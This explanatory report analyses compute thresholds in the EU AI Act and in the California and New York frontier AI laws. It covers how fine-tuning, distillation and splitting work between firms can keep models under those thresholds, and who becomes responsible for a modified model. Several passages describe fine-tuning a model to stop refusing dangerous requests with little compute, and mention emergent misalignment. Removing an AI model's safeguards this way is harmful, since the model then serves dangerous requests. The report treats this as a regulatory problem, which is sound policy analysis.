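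The Commission set the threshold as a proportion of the original model's training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The formula for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, so the number of parameters cancels out when the fine-tuner's compute is divided by the original developer's. A fine-tuner that trains the whole model therefore crosses the threshold when it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, whatever the model's size.

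A firm has to do a great deal of fine-tuning to cross the compute threshold for modified models. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might meet this criterion, and described it as mainly forward-looking. A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the firm also takes on testing, risk reduction and incident reporting. The Commission's reason is that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a heavy modification would change the risks.

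When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, either the customer or the developer could count as the one who modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would often point to the developer.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has probably not revised them since publishing them on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives two publication dates in 2026, 28 April and 18 July, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text. In May 2026, the Commission's publication page listed only the 2025 version.

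The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients and gives the date as 1 September, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also places the first requests in August.

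The best-known follow-up concerns two base developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic about similar incidents with its own models. The questions covered how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The legal basis is open to dispute because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing.

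Little of this involves checking the compute figures themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use. The criticism seems fair, because a developer close to the threshold has an interest in a low estimate and outsiders rarely have the records to contradict it.

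### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model.

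The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer therefore cannot stay below 10^26 by calling the last part of its own training an update. The wording is less clear about an independent fine-tuner that starts from someone else's frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use. On the more natural reading, a fine-tuner using far less than 10^26 itself is not a frontier developer, however large the model it began with. The law has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule and no clause on distillation.

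SB 53 then separates developers by revenue. A frontier developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are people or entities that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it. A wealthy group therefore can't avoid the test by putting its model in a subsidiary with no sales, but the revenues of independent customers and suppliers don't count.

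All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The revenue test for large developers adds duties only for firms already above the compute threshold, so a firm below it isn't covered, however high its revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

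New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments. These brought it close to California's law, including the 10^26 threshold and a $500 million revenue test, which replaced the test of developers' spending.

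Two earlier American attempts at regulation addressed problems that SB 53 does not. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which directly addressed the worry about small, specialised models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuner that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million to modify a covered model. The compute figure was three tenths of the bill's main threshold, close to the proportion the Commission later chose, but it did not vary with the size of the original model.

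### Federal proposals

Several bills are before Congress. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers would have to put systems above that threshold through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them. Mills reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

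A federal law could also override the state ones. President Trump pressed for this in a December 2025 executive order, which called for a single national framework and told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot override SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

### Base, Tuner and App under these rules

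The three hypothetical firms introduced earlier come out differently in Brussels and Sacramento.

| Firm | Training compute | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Provider of a systemic-risk model | Below 10^26, so no duties |
| Tuner | 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP | Not a provider, if it can find out Base's total | No duties |
| App | None | Duties for AI systems only | No duties |

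Base's estimated compute is above the EU threshold of 10^25, and would be even if the true figure were 30% lower. The EU can treat Base as a provider even though it is based abroad, as long as its model counts as being on the EU market. Base has used less than a fifth of California's threshold amount. Adding Tuner's compute would bring the total to 2.28 × 10^25, which is still below that threshold.

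The EU rule sets the threshold at one third of Base's total, which is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Tuner is below it at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Tuner used 4 trillion tokens and would have needed more than 5 trillion to exceed the threshold. But if Base had overestimated and its true total were 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the permitted error, the threshold would be 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP and Tuner would be over it.

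The result also depends on what Base discloses. Tuner has the weights, so it knows how many parameters the model has, but it may not know how many tokens Base trained it on. If Base won't tell it and Tuner can't estimate the original training compute another way, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP applies. Tuner's compute is well above that, so the same work now makes it the provider of a systemic-risk model. It then has to notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties. A fine-tuner in this position should ask for the compute figure before it starts training.

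App is the provider of an AI system but not of a model, because it has done no training. It generally has to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. If its product has a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, further duties apply from 2 December 2027. App is entitled to documentation from the model's provider and can complain to the AI Office if that provider breaks the rules.

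If all the training figures were six times larger, Base would have used 1.08 × 10^26 operations and would become a frontier developer under California's SB 53. It would have the heavier duties if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million. Tuner's share would be 2.88 × 10^25 operations, and on the natural reading of SB 53 it would still have no duties, even though it would be selling a modified frontier model.

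## How can dividing the work keep everyone under a threshold?

Tuner, the hypothetical fine-tuner, adds 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training to Base's model without becoming a provider in the EU, because that is less than a third of the compute Base used. Another firm could then do the same to Tuner's version, and another after that. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to build a more capable model without a matching rise in the compute that the law counts. A developer can train an existing model further, use one model to teach another, enlarge a trained model, or use more compute each time the model answers.

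They were mainly thinking of a single developer, but separate firms can take the same steps. Their survey of the law is out of date because the Commission has since published its guidelines, President Trump has revoked the American order they examined, and the California bill they discussed never became law. Their technical estimates are still useful, though they warn that the figures come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings.

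### Training an existing model further

Suppose a developer has a model just below a threshold. Training a bigger one from scratch would cross the threshold, so the developer trains the old model for longer on general data and treats this as a separate run. This saves no compute, and it keeps the developer under the threshold only if the regulator counts the two runs separately.

Pistillo and Villalobos therefore estimate how much further training amounts to a new training run in disguise. They start from the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and from a 2022 study known as Chinchilla, which measured how loss falls as compute rises. They take loss to fall with compute to the power of 0.15. They also put the random variation in loss at about 1%, so they want to see a fall of 2% before they call an improvement real. That takes

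0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute. The increase is 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls well below 15%. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2023 estimate that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. But that estimate was made before developers began training models extensively to reason. Leading developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining (the first long run on general data) and later stages, so it is hard to say how often further training now passes 15%.

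Smaller amounts of compute can matter too. Pistillo and Villalobos show that three families of models scored better on tests after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute. They also mention a technique, UL2R, that reportedly gives large gains with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. A model's loss is also a poor measure of its safeguards, which fine-tuning on a hundred examples can badly weaken.

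### Using one model to teach another

In distillation, the stronger model is usually called the teacher and the new one the student. Pistillo and Villalobos add two related techniques from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In "kickstarting", trained models demonstrate a task to a student, which may later outperform them. In "reincarnation", a developer uses earlier models to speed up the training of a new one.

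They estimate that these techniques can cut training compute by up to a factor of 10. For kickstarting, the estimate rests on an experiment in which the student needed about a tenth as many steps to match a model trained from scratch. For reincarnation, the reported savings are a factor of 10 to 15 for matching the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 for surpassing it.

The evidence for a factor of 10 is weaker for distillation, the technique that matters most for language models. Much of it compares model sizes. TinyBERT, for example, is 7.5 times smaller than BERT, the model it learned from, but a smaller model isn't necessarily as good. In the paper's clearest comparison at equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5, so 10 is better read as an upper limit.

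New York's original RAISE Act addressed this problem in its definition of distillation, which covered using a larger model "or its output" to train a smaller one with similar capabilities (quoted in Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

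### Enlarging a trained model

A developer can also add new parameters to a trained model and continue training. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report compute savings of 20% to 76%. The highest figure is for DeiT-B, an image model, while the savings they cite for BERT-Base and two small GPT models range from about 22% to 60%. These models are all tiny by current standards, and it isn't clear that the savings would be as large at 10^25 FLOP.

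This route is less useful for dividing work between firms. In one example, training the small model took only 1% of the total compute. An outside firm that did the other 99% would far exceed the EU's one-third limit and become a provider.

### Moving compute from training to use

The last route is to use more compute per request without changing how the model is trained. A developer can have the model write many answers to a question and pick the best, or have it reason at length before answering. Either method can make a smaller model perform like a larger one.

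To measure this, Pistillo and Villalobos need a baseline for how much compute a model normally uses to generate each token. Developers commonly increase training data in proportion to the number of parameters, N. Training compute is then proportional to N², while compute per token is proportional to N, so compute per token grows as the square root of training compute. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, Pistillo and Villalobos put the baseline at about 10^11 FLOP per token.

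One estimate is that running a model with 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving. Mathematics and coding are exceptions, where running the model with 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. The evidence comes largely from repeated sampling. On one mathematics test, taking ten times as many samples helped about as much as training with five times the compute.

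Pistillo and Villalobos point out that this may be a poor way to evade the law, because the developer pays the extra cost on every request. But another firm in the supply chain can easily do it instead. App, which has done no training, could pay for a thousand answers to each difficult question and keep the best one.

The table compares how current rules treat the four routes.

| Route | EU guidelines | California and New York |
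|---|---|---|
| Further training | The provider's own work counts; another firm becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Counts towards 10^26 when the developer applies it to an earlier model |
| Distillation | Generating private training data counts, but training the teacher does not | No rule on distillation |
| Enlarging a model | All the compute counts, including what produced the reused weights | Probably counts as a "material modification" |
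| More compute in use | Does not count | Does not count |

*Beyond Training* (2026) says that the EU threshold does not address the compute used to run a model, and that enforcement in that area remains an open problem. The rules now cover further training and enlargement by a single developer fairly well, but they cover distillation and work passed between independent firms much less well.

### Three cases under the EU guidelines

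Three unrelated firms each add 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to Base's model, one after another. The total goes from 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.24 × 10^25, an increase of 80%. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" in such a chain is Base's or the version each firm received. Each firm adds 27% if it is Base's, while the three add 27%, 21% and 17% if it is the version each received. Each firm's increase is below a third either way, so none of them becomes the provider of a new model.

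If more firms join in and each compares its work with the version it received, n firms can multiply the total by almost (4/3)^n, which is 2.4 for three firms and 4.2 for five. Base still has duties for the model it released. The European Commission puts duties on heavy modifiers because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what their changes will do. Base is no better placed to foresee the combined work of three firms it may never have dealt with.

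This result holds only if the firms know or can estimate the original compute. Otherwise the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24 applies, and all three become providers. Base would therefore spare its customers these duties by disclosing its compute.

One developer could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another firm could then fine-tune it with 2.9 × 10^24 more. The total, 1.19 × 10^25, is above the threshold for systemic-risk models. The original developer stopped below that threshold and had no part in the later work. The fine-tuner isn't a provider under the one-third test, because it added only 32% of the original compute. On a literal reading, the finished model is presumed to pose systemic risk, but no firm has to notify the Commission.

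That reading would probably fail if challenged. The one-third figure is only an indication of a significant change, and the Commission could reasonably decide that pushing a model past 10^25 also counts as one. And if the fine-tuner didn't know the original compute and couldn't estimate it, its limit would be 3.3 × 10^22, a third of the lower threshold for general-purpose models, and it has used almost 90 times that amount.

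A firm could train a small student model on a large teacher's answers using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, including the compute for generating those answers. Training the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, but this doesn't count toward the student's total, so the student stays below the threshold of 10^25. If distillation really can reduce the compute needed by a factor of 10, 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a student to match this teacher, so the firm's student could match it too.

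This works only if the firm trains the student from scratch. If the firm starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights also counts toward the threshold.

The teacher and student may also come from the same developer. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer that trains a large "incognito" teacher, never releases it and sells only the student. The guidelines don't count the teacher's training, whoever did it. But they also treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model, and they mention distillation when explaining why. The Commission might therefore argue that the student is a later stage of the teacher. It might also argue that the teacher is already on the market, since a model can count as being on the market if a firm uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product.

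### How far the Commission's replies go

The Commission counts work done on the original provider's behalf as the provider's own. If Base had hired the three fine-tuners, all 3.24 × 10^25 FLOP would belong to one model, and Base would be responsible for it. If firms formed a consortium, the Commission would usually treat its coordinator as the provider. These rules work well against a developer that splits up its training to avoid the law, provided the Commission can find the contracts. They don't cover three firms that build on each other's work without any arrangement, which is how model families on Hugging Face normally grow.

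The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, which in principle covers all three cases. But it first has to find out that the model exists, and in the first two cases it would also have to decide which firm is the provider.

The standard for designation also keeps rising because it depends on the most advanced models of the day. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a tenfold increase in under two years. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP may no longer be close to the most advanced, in which case the Commission would have little reason to designate it. The gap would matter more if firms divided a much larger total in the same way.

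### Evasion or ordinary efficiency?

A developer is evading the rule if it splits a training run among several firms so that none of them has to report it, but not if it distils a large model because the small one is cheaper to run, even if the compute totals are the same. There is plenty of evidence that developers use methods like distillation for efficiency. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described distillation in 2015, years before any law had a compute threshold, and developers everywhere fine-tune because it is cheap.

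Evidence that anyone divides work to stay under a threshold is much harder to find. This is only mildly reassuring, because regulators aren't equipped to notice it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the regimes it examines rely on developers' own figures and have no independent way to check whether anyone has used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold.

The best-documented dispute about distillation concerns Chinese developers and American models. On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through grey-market resellers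 known as "transfer stations", and spread their requests over many providers to avoid detection.

The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. A compute total is misleading in the same way if it omits the compute used to train the teacher model.

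The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but either way the list is weak evidence about how the original R1 was trained.

China rejected the accusations the next day. The foreign ministry called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance", as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports. The commerce ministry defended distillation itself as a neutral technique that American companies use too, Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese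 firms. Chen and Li complain that the advisory offered no evidence.

Some evidence has come from the Chinese side. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and reported the results in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Even if each example were 10,000 tokens long, one pass through them would take only

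6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.075 × 10^8) ≈ 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/700 of the EU's lowest limit for fine-tuners. The project shows how little compute a firm needs to pass on something from a model that took far more compute to train, though a project this small wouldn't have reproduced o1.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Reuters found that the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper, but it found no documents instructing companies to distil American models.

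The companies' motives are money and a shortage of chips. They may well have evaded American firms' controls and broken those firms' terms of use, but neither the advisory nor the Reuters review gives any sign that they were trying to stay under a compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold aren't dangerous. Widespread distillation, whatever its purpose, makes the second condition harder to rely on.

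### Counting further training above 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that the US count further training towards 10^26 if it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one round or several. The example they give is wrong. They write that under a 15% rule, models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold. Adding 15% to such a model gives about 1.7 × 10^25, less than a fifth of 10^26. A model that receives exactly 15% more training needs to start at

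10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25

They seem to have taken 15% of the threshold itself, which gives 1.5 × 10^25. The mistake affects their example and not the rule, but they also use the figure to estimate how many developers regulators would have to watch.

California and New York already go further than this proposal for a developer's own work, because they count any amount of later training. A 15% limit would be more useful in Europe, where it could replace the one-third rule. All three fine-tuners in the first case would then become providers, as would the fine-tuner in the second.

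Firms could still stay under the threshold by taking smaller steps. If six firms in turn each added 14% to the compute used so far, they would more than double the original total. Counting all the rounds together would solve this, but somebody has to keep the running total, and a fine-tuner that isn't a provider has no duty under these rules to document its compute for the next firm. Requiring each firm to pass on that total with the weights would take little effort and be more useful than arguing over whether the threshold should be 15% or 33%.

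Some proposals for international agreements use a fixed limit instead. Of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), one would prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of training after pretraining, a tenth of its limit on total training. A fixed limit is easy to apply because a firm only needs to know its own compute. But it is stricter for firms that fine-tune large models, because each token takes more compute, which is why the Commission chose a proportion.

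### Special rules for distilled models

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes for distillation. Duties could apply to a student model whenever its teacher model is above the threshold, or the threshold for student models could be ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the US.

A rule based only on the teacher model would cover far too many models. Anyone who trained a small model on a few thousand of GPT's answers would have the duties of a leading developer. New York's original clause avoided this by covering distilled models only if the compute used to distill them cost more than $5 million.

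The lower threshold is more workable, and it would cover the student in the third case. *Small models, big threats* (2026) objects that simply adjusting compute limits to stop attacks with small models would disrupt many legitimate business and academic uses. That objection applies less to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a firm would have to spend about $1 million to reach it at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use, about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. The tenfold reduction is still hard to defend, since their own comparison at equal performance found a saving of 2.5 times. The threshold would also be difficult to enforce, because a developer that collected its teacher's answers through resellers is unlikely to declare them.

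### Testing capabilities

A regulator could judge a model by what it can do rather than by how a firm built it. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 included such a test. It covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well on standard benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The legislature later replaced this wording.

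A capability test covers all three cases and every route, including extra compute used when the model is run, if the testers account for it. But it can't be done until the model is finished. The regulator must also keep replacing the tests as models improve, and watch any developer that would gain from a low score.

A regulator can't examine all of the more than three million models on Hugging Face, so it needs a quick first filter. Compute is the obvious one, ideally the running total for the whole chain, perhaps along with the number of users. *Beyond Training* also keeps compute thresholds as a first filter, but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

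### Attaching duties to firms instead of models

The law could also base a firm's duties on its size or research spending, regardless of how much compute any one model used. A large developer would then not avoid those duties by keeping a teacher model in-house, splitting its work into separate runs, or shifting compute from training models to running them.

The $500 million revenue test in the American state laws partly addresses this problem, but it applies only to developers that also have a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York will also require large frontier developers to file statements naming certain owners, which should make it harder to hide that several small companies belong to one group.

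Revenue is an odd measure of risk because a new company with billions from investors and no product could train a very capable model before it had any sales. Spending is closer to the activity that worries regulators. New York's original law used a spending test, covering developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The total added up compute costs across models, so a developer couldn't stay under $100 million by dividing the work among several of them.

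Neither measure does much about work that independent firms divide among themselves. At $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP, each fine-tuner in the first case spends about $4.8 million, and the one in the second case spends $2.9 million. Training the student model in the third costs about $8 million. No firm would reach $100 million in spending through this work, and a small firm wouldn't have $500 million in revenue either. Lowering the limits far enough to include these firms would bring in thousands of companies that do nothing dangerous. Duties on firms are a good way to stop one large developer from dividing its own work, but for a chain of small firms, the regulator still has to look at the finished model and decide which firms should answer for it.

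## When does a modified model need a new responsible party?

Tuner could do two very different jobs without reaching the EU's one-third limit for fine-tuners. In the language job, it trains Base's model on 4 trillion tokens of ordinary text in languages that Base neglected. In the refusal job, it trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 1,000 examples of about 1,000 tokens each. The refusal job takes

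6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^6 = 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP

This job used about one fifteen-millionth of the compute Base used, which costs just over a dollar at the price Pistillo and Villalobos use. Yet it is plainly more dangerous than the language job. If Tuner had used 6 trillion tokens for the language job instead of 4 trillion, it would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model, although more text in Finnish or Swahili probably wouldn't make the model any more dangerous.

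Cheap changes can add abilities as well as remove safeguards. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training compute would have had the same effect as each improvement made after training. For most of the techniques, matching the gain in test scores would have taken more than five times the training compute, and for many, more than twenty times.

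### Who answers below one third?

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's note, identifies a gap in the EU rules. Neither the AI Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that a modification complies if it is too small to make the modifier a new provider. Orrick reads the rules as implying that the original provider is responsible, even though it did not make the change. But fine-tuners have no duty to tell the original provider what they did, so possibly nobody updates the model's documentation, even if the new training data has given the model different biases and risks.

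Orrick advises base developers to close the gap by contract. A licence can require fine-tuners to report their changes, allow audits, supply documents and cover any fines they cause. This should work reasonably well between companies that deal with each other directly. Contracts work less well for open models, because a developer that restricts how people may modify its model can lose the Act's open-source exemptions. The Commission allows some safety-related restrictions but has not defined them. Base has no exemption to lose, since its model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but it would struggle to enforce a contract against strangers who download the weights.

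A fine-tuner that sells the modified model under its own name may be an exception. Orrick finds support for this in the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission cites. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, law professor Hacker and operations management professor Holweg reach a similar view by analogy with the Act's rule for high-risk systems. They think a company that offers its staff a version of GPT-4 called "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider, but could avoid this by choosing a fantasy name such as "UnicornGPT".

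A broad reading of "provider" would cover almost anyone who uploads a fine-tuned model under their own brand. That is hard to reconcile with the *General FAQ*, where the European Commission expects fine-tuners to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

The Act has a fuller rule for high-risk systems. A firm becomes the new provider if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the original provider's conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants and then uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion, with new data and a video feature. The conformity assessment provides a baseline for judging such changes, but general-purpose systems usually have none.

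Schnurr also imagines a case that a baseline does not settle, in which four vendors' systems in a hospital feed results to one another. One vendor recalibrates its surgical risk score under a plan it declared in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification. But another vendor's ward monitor uses that score to determine when to raise an alarm, and the monitor may now work worse even though nobody has changed it.

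A company can also become a provider without training a model. Hacker and Holweg say a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its HR department uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates. Schnurr is less sure this applies when staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves, and worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in that question, supported the series that included Schnurr's paper. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

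### Measuring a change in behaviour

The obvious baseline for a modified general-purpose model is the original model. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to measure how much a modified model's behaviour differs from the original's. They wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, but the views are their own.

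The first method compares capability profiles. Testers estimate each model's level in four broad cognitive domains, using tasks of graded difficulty, and add up the absolute differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

If fine-tuning raises a model's level by 1 in one domain and by 2 in another, the distance is 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered counting only the largest change, here 2, but they prefer the sum because successive changes add up. If a second firm then raises the level in a third domain by 1, the final model is at a distance of 4 from the original. Summing would help a regulator detect the combined effect of a chain of fine-tuners who each make a modest change, provided that the regulator measures from the first model and the firms' changes don't cancel out.

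The second method compares the models' answers to individual questions, using a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probability agreement):

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In its simplest form, observed agreement is the share of multiple-choice questions on which both models pick the same option. The fuller version uses the probability each model gives to every option. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. For two models that are each right 80% of the time, on questions with four options, it is

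(0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3) ≈ 0.65

If the models actually agree on 95% of questions, κ is about 0.86, so they are very alike. If they agree on 75%, κ is about 0.28.

The two methods can give different results. A fine-tuned model may get different questions right while its overall level stays the same, which only CAPA would detect. Or it may answer exactly as before up to some level of difficulty and do much better on the next, which changes CAPA little but the profile a lot. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions.

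That choice makes sense for deciding whether two models are the same, but it is a poor way to detect danger. A model that has stopped refusing requests may know just as much as before. Tuner's refusal job could therefore barely change the capability profile, while the language job might change it noticeably. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, can change its risk while its capabilities stay the same. They leave a propensity profile for future work, although it is probably more urgent for safety than the capability profile. CAPA would detect the refusal job only if the questions included suitable harmful requests.

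Testing every modified model would be expensive, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the cost of the change, the compute, the amount and variety of data, or the share of parameters altered. A proxy is useful only if it predicts the change in behaviour. To test a proxy, researchers would apply one method of modification at different strengths to several models and measure how much each model's behaviour changes. For example, they could store the weights of GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B with 8, 6 and 4 bits per number. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe these experiments but did not run them. They expect the results to differ between methods, and between adding skills and removing them, because removing a skill is much easier.

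The researchers set no cut-off for either method. They regard choosing one as mainly a legal and policy decision, and they lacked data on how many modified models each cut-off would treat as new. Those are fair reasons for stopping there, but without a cut-off, a fine-tuner like Tuner can't yet use either method to work out its duties.

### Compute plus a look at the consequences

Hacker and Holweg consider treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until the firm that fine-tuned it proves otherwise. This would suit fine-tuning, whose effects are unpredictable, but would overwhelm many small firms. A test based on compute alone is easy to apply but misses dangerous changes that take little compute. They propose keeping the one-third compute threshold and adding "consequence scanning", in which a firm works through who its change could affect and what might go wrong. They take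 this from failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, frequency and how hard they are to detect. A firm would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the scan revealed a major new or increased risk.

To show what the scan adds, they compare two companies that let a model look up documents without changing its weights. The company that connects an ordinary corporate archive remains free of provider duties, but the one that connects the files of a nuclear safety agency may become a provider. Similarly, fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data usually raises no concern, but fine-tuning on a small dataset of hate speech does. Under their proposal, the firm would take on the extra duties for systemic-risk models only if the new risk is itself systemic.

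On this view, a serious risk doesn't always mean there is a new model provider. Suppose a maintenance assistant relies on an outdated manual in its database and a worker is hurt. The fault is in the database, and tests of the model could miss it because testers would compare its answers with the same outdated manual. Hacker and Holweg would leave this case to ordinary liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

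Under this test, Tuner would become a provider for the refusal job but probably not for the language job, which is the right result. Cases are harder when the fine-tuner doesn't know that anything has gone wrong. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", where narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unexpected ways. A firm is unlikely to predict such behavior just by thinking through the consequences, so the scan needs to include tests of the modified model. Hacker and Holweg ask for such tests after some kinds of training, and they recommend running the same tests on the original model and the modified one to find out which firm introduced a fault.

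They were responding to the Commission's April 2025 draft, under which a fine-tuner would also have become a provider if its work took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. This rule would have covered the fine-tuner in the previous section that pushed a model over that threshold without becoming a provider. The published one-third criterion does not include it.

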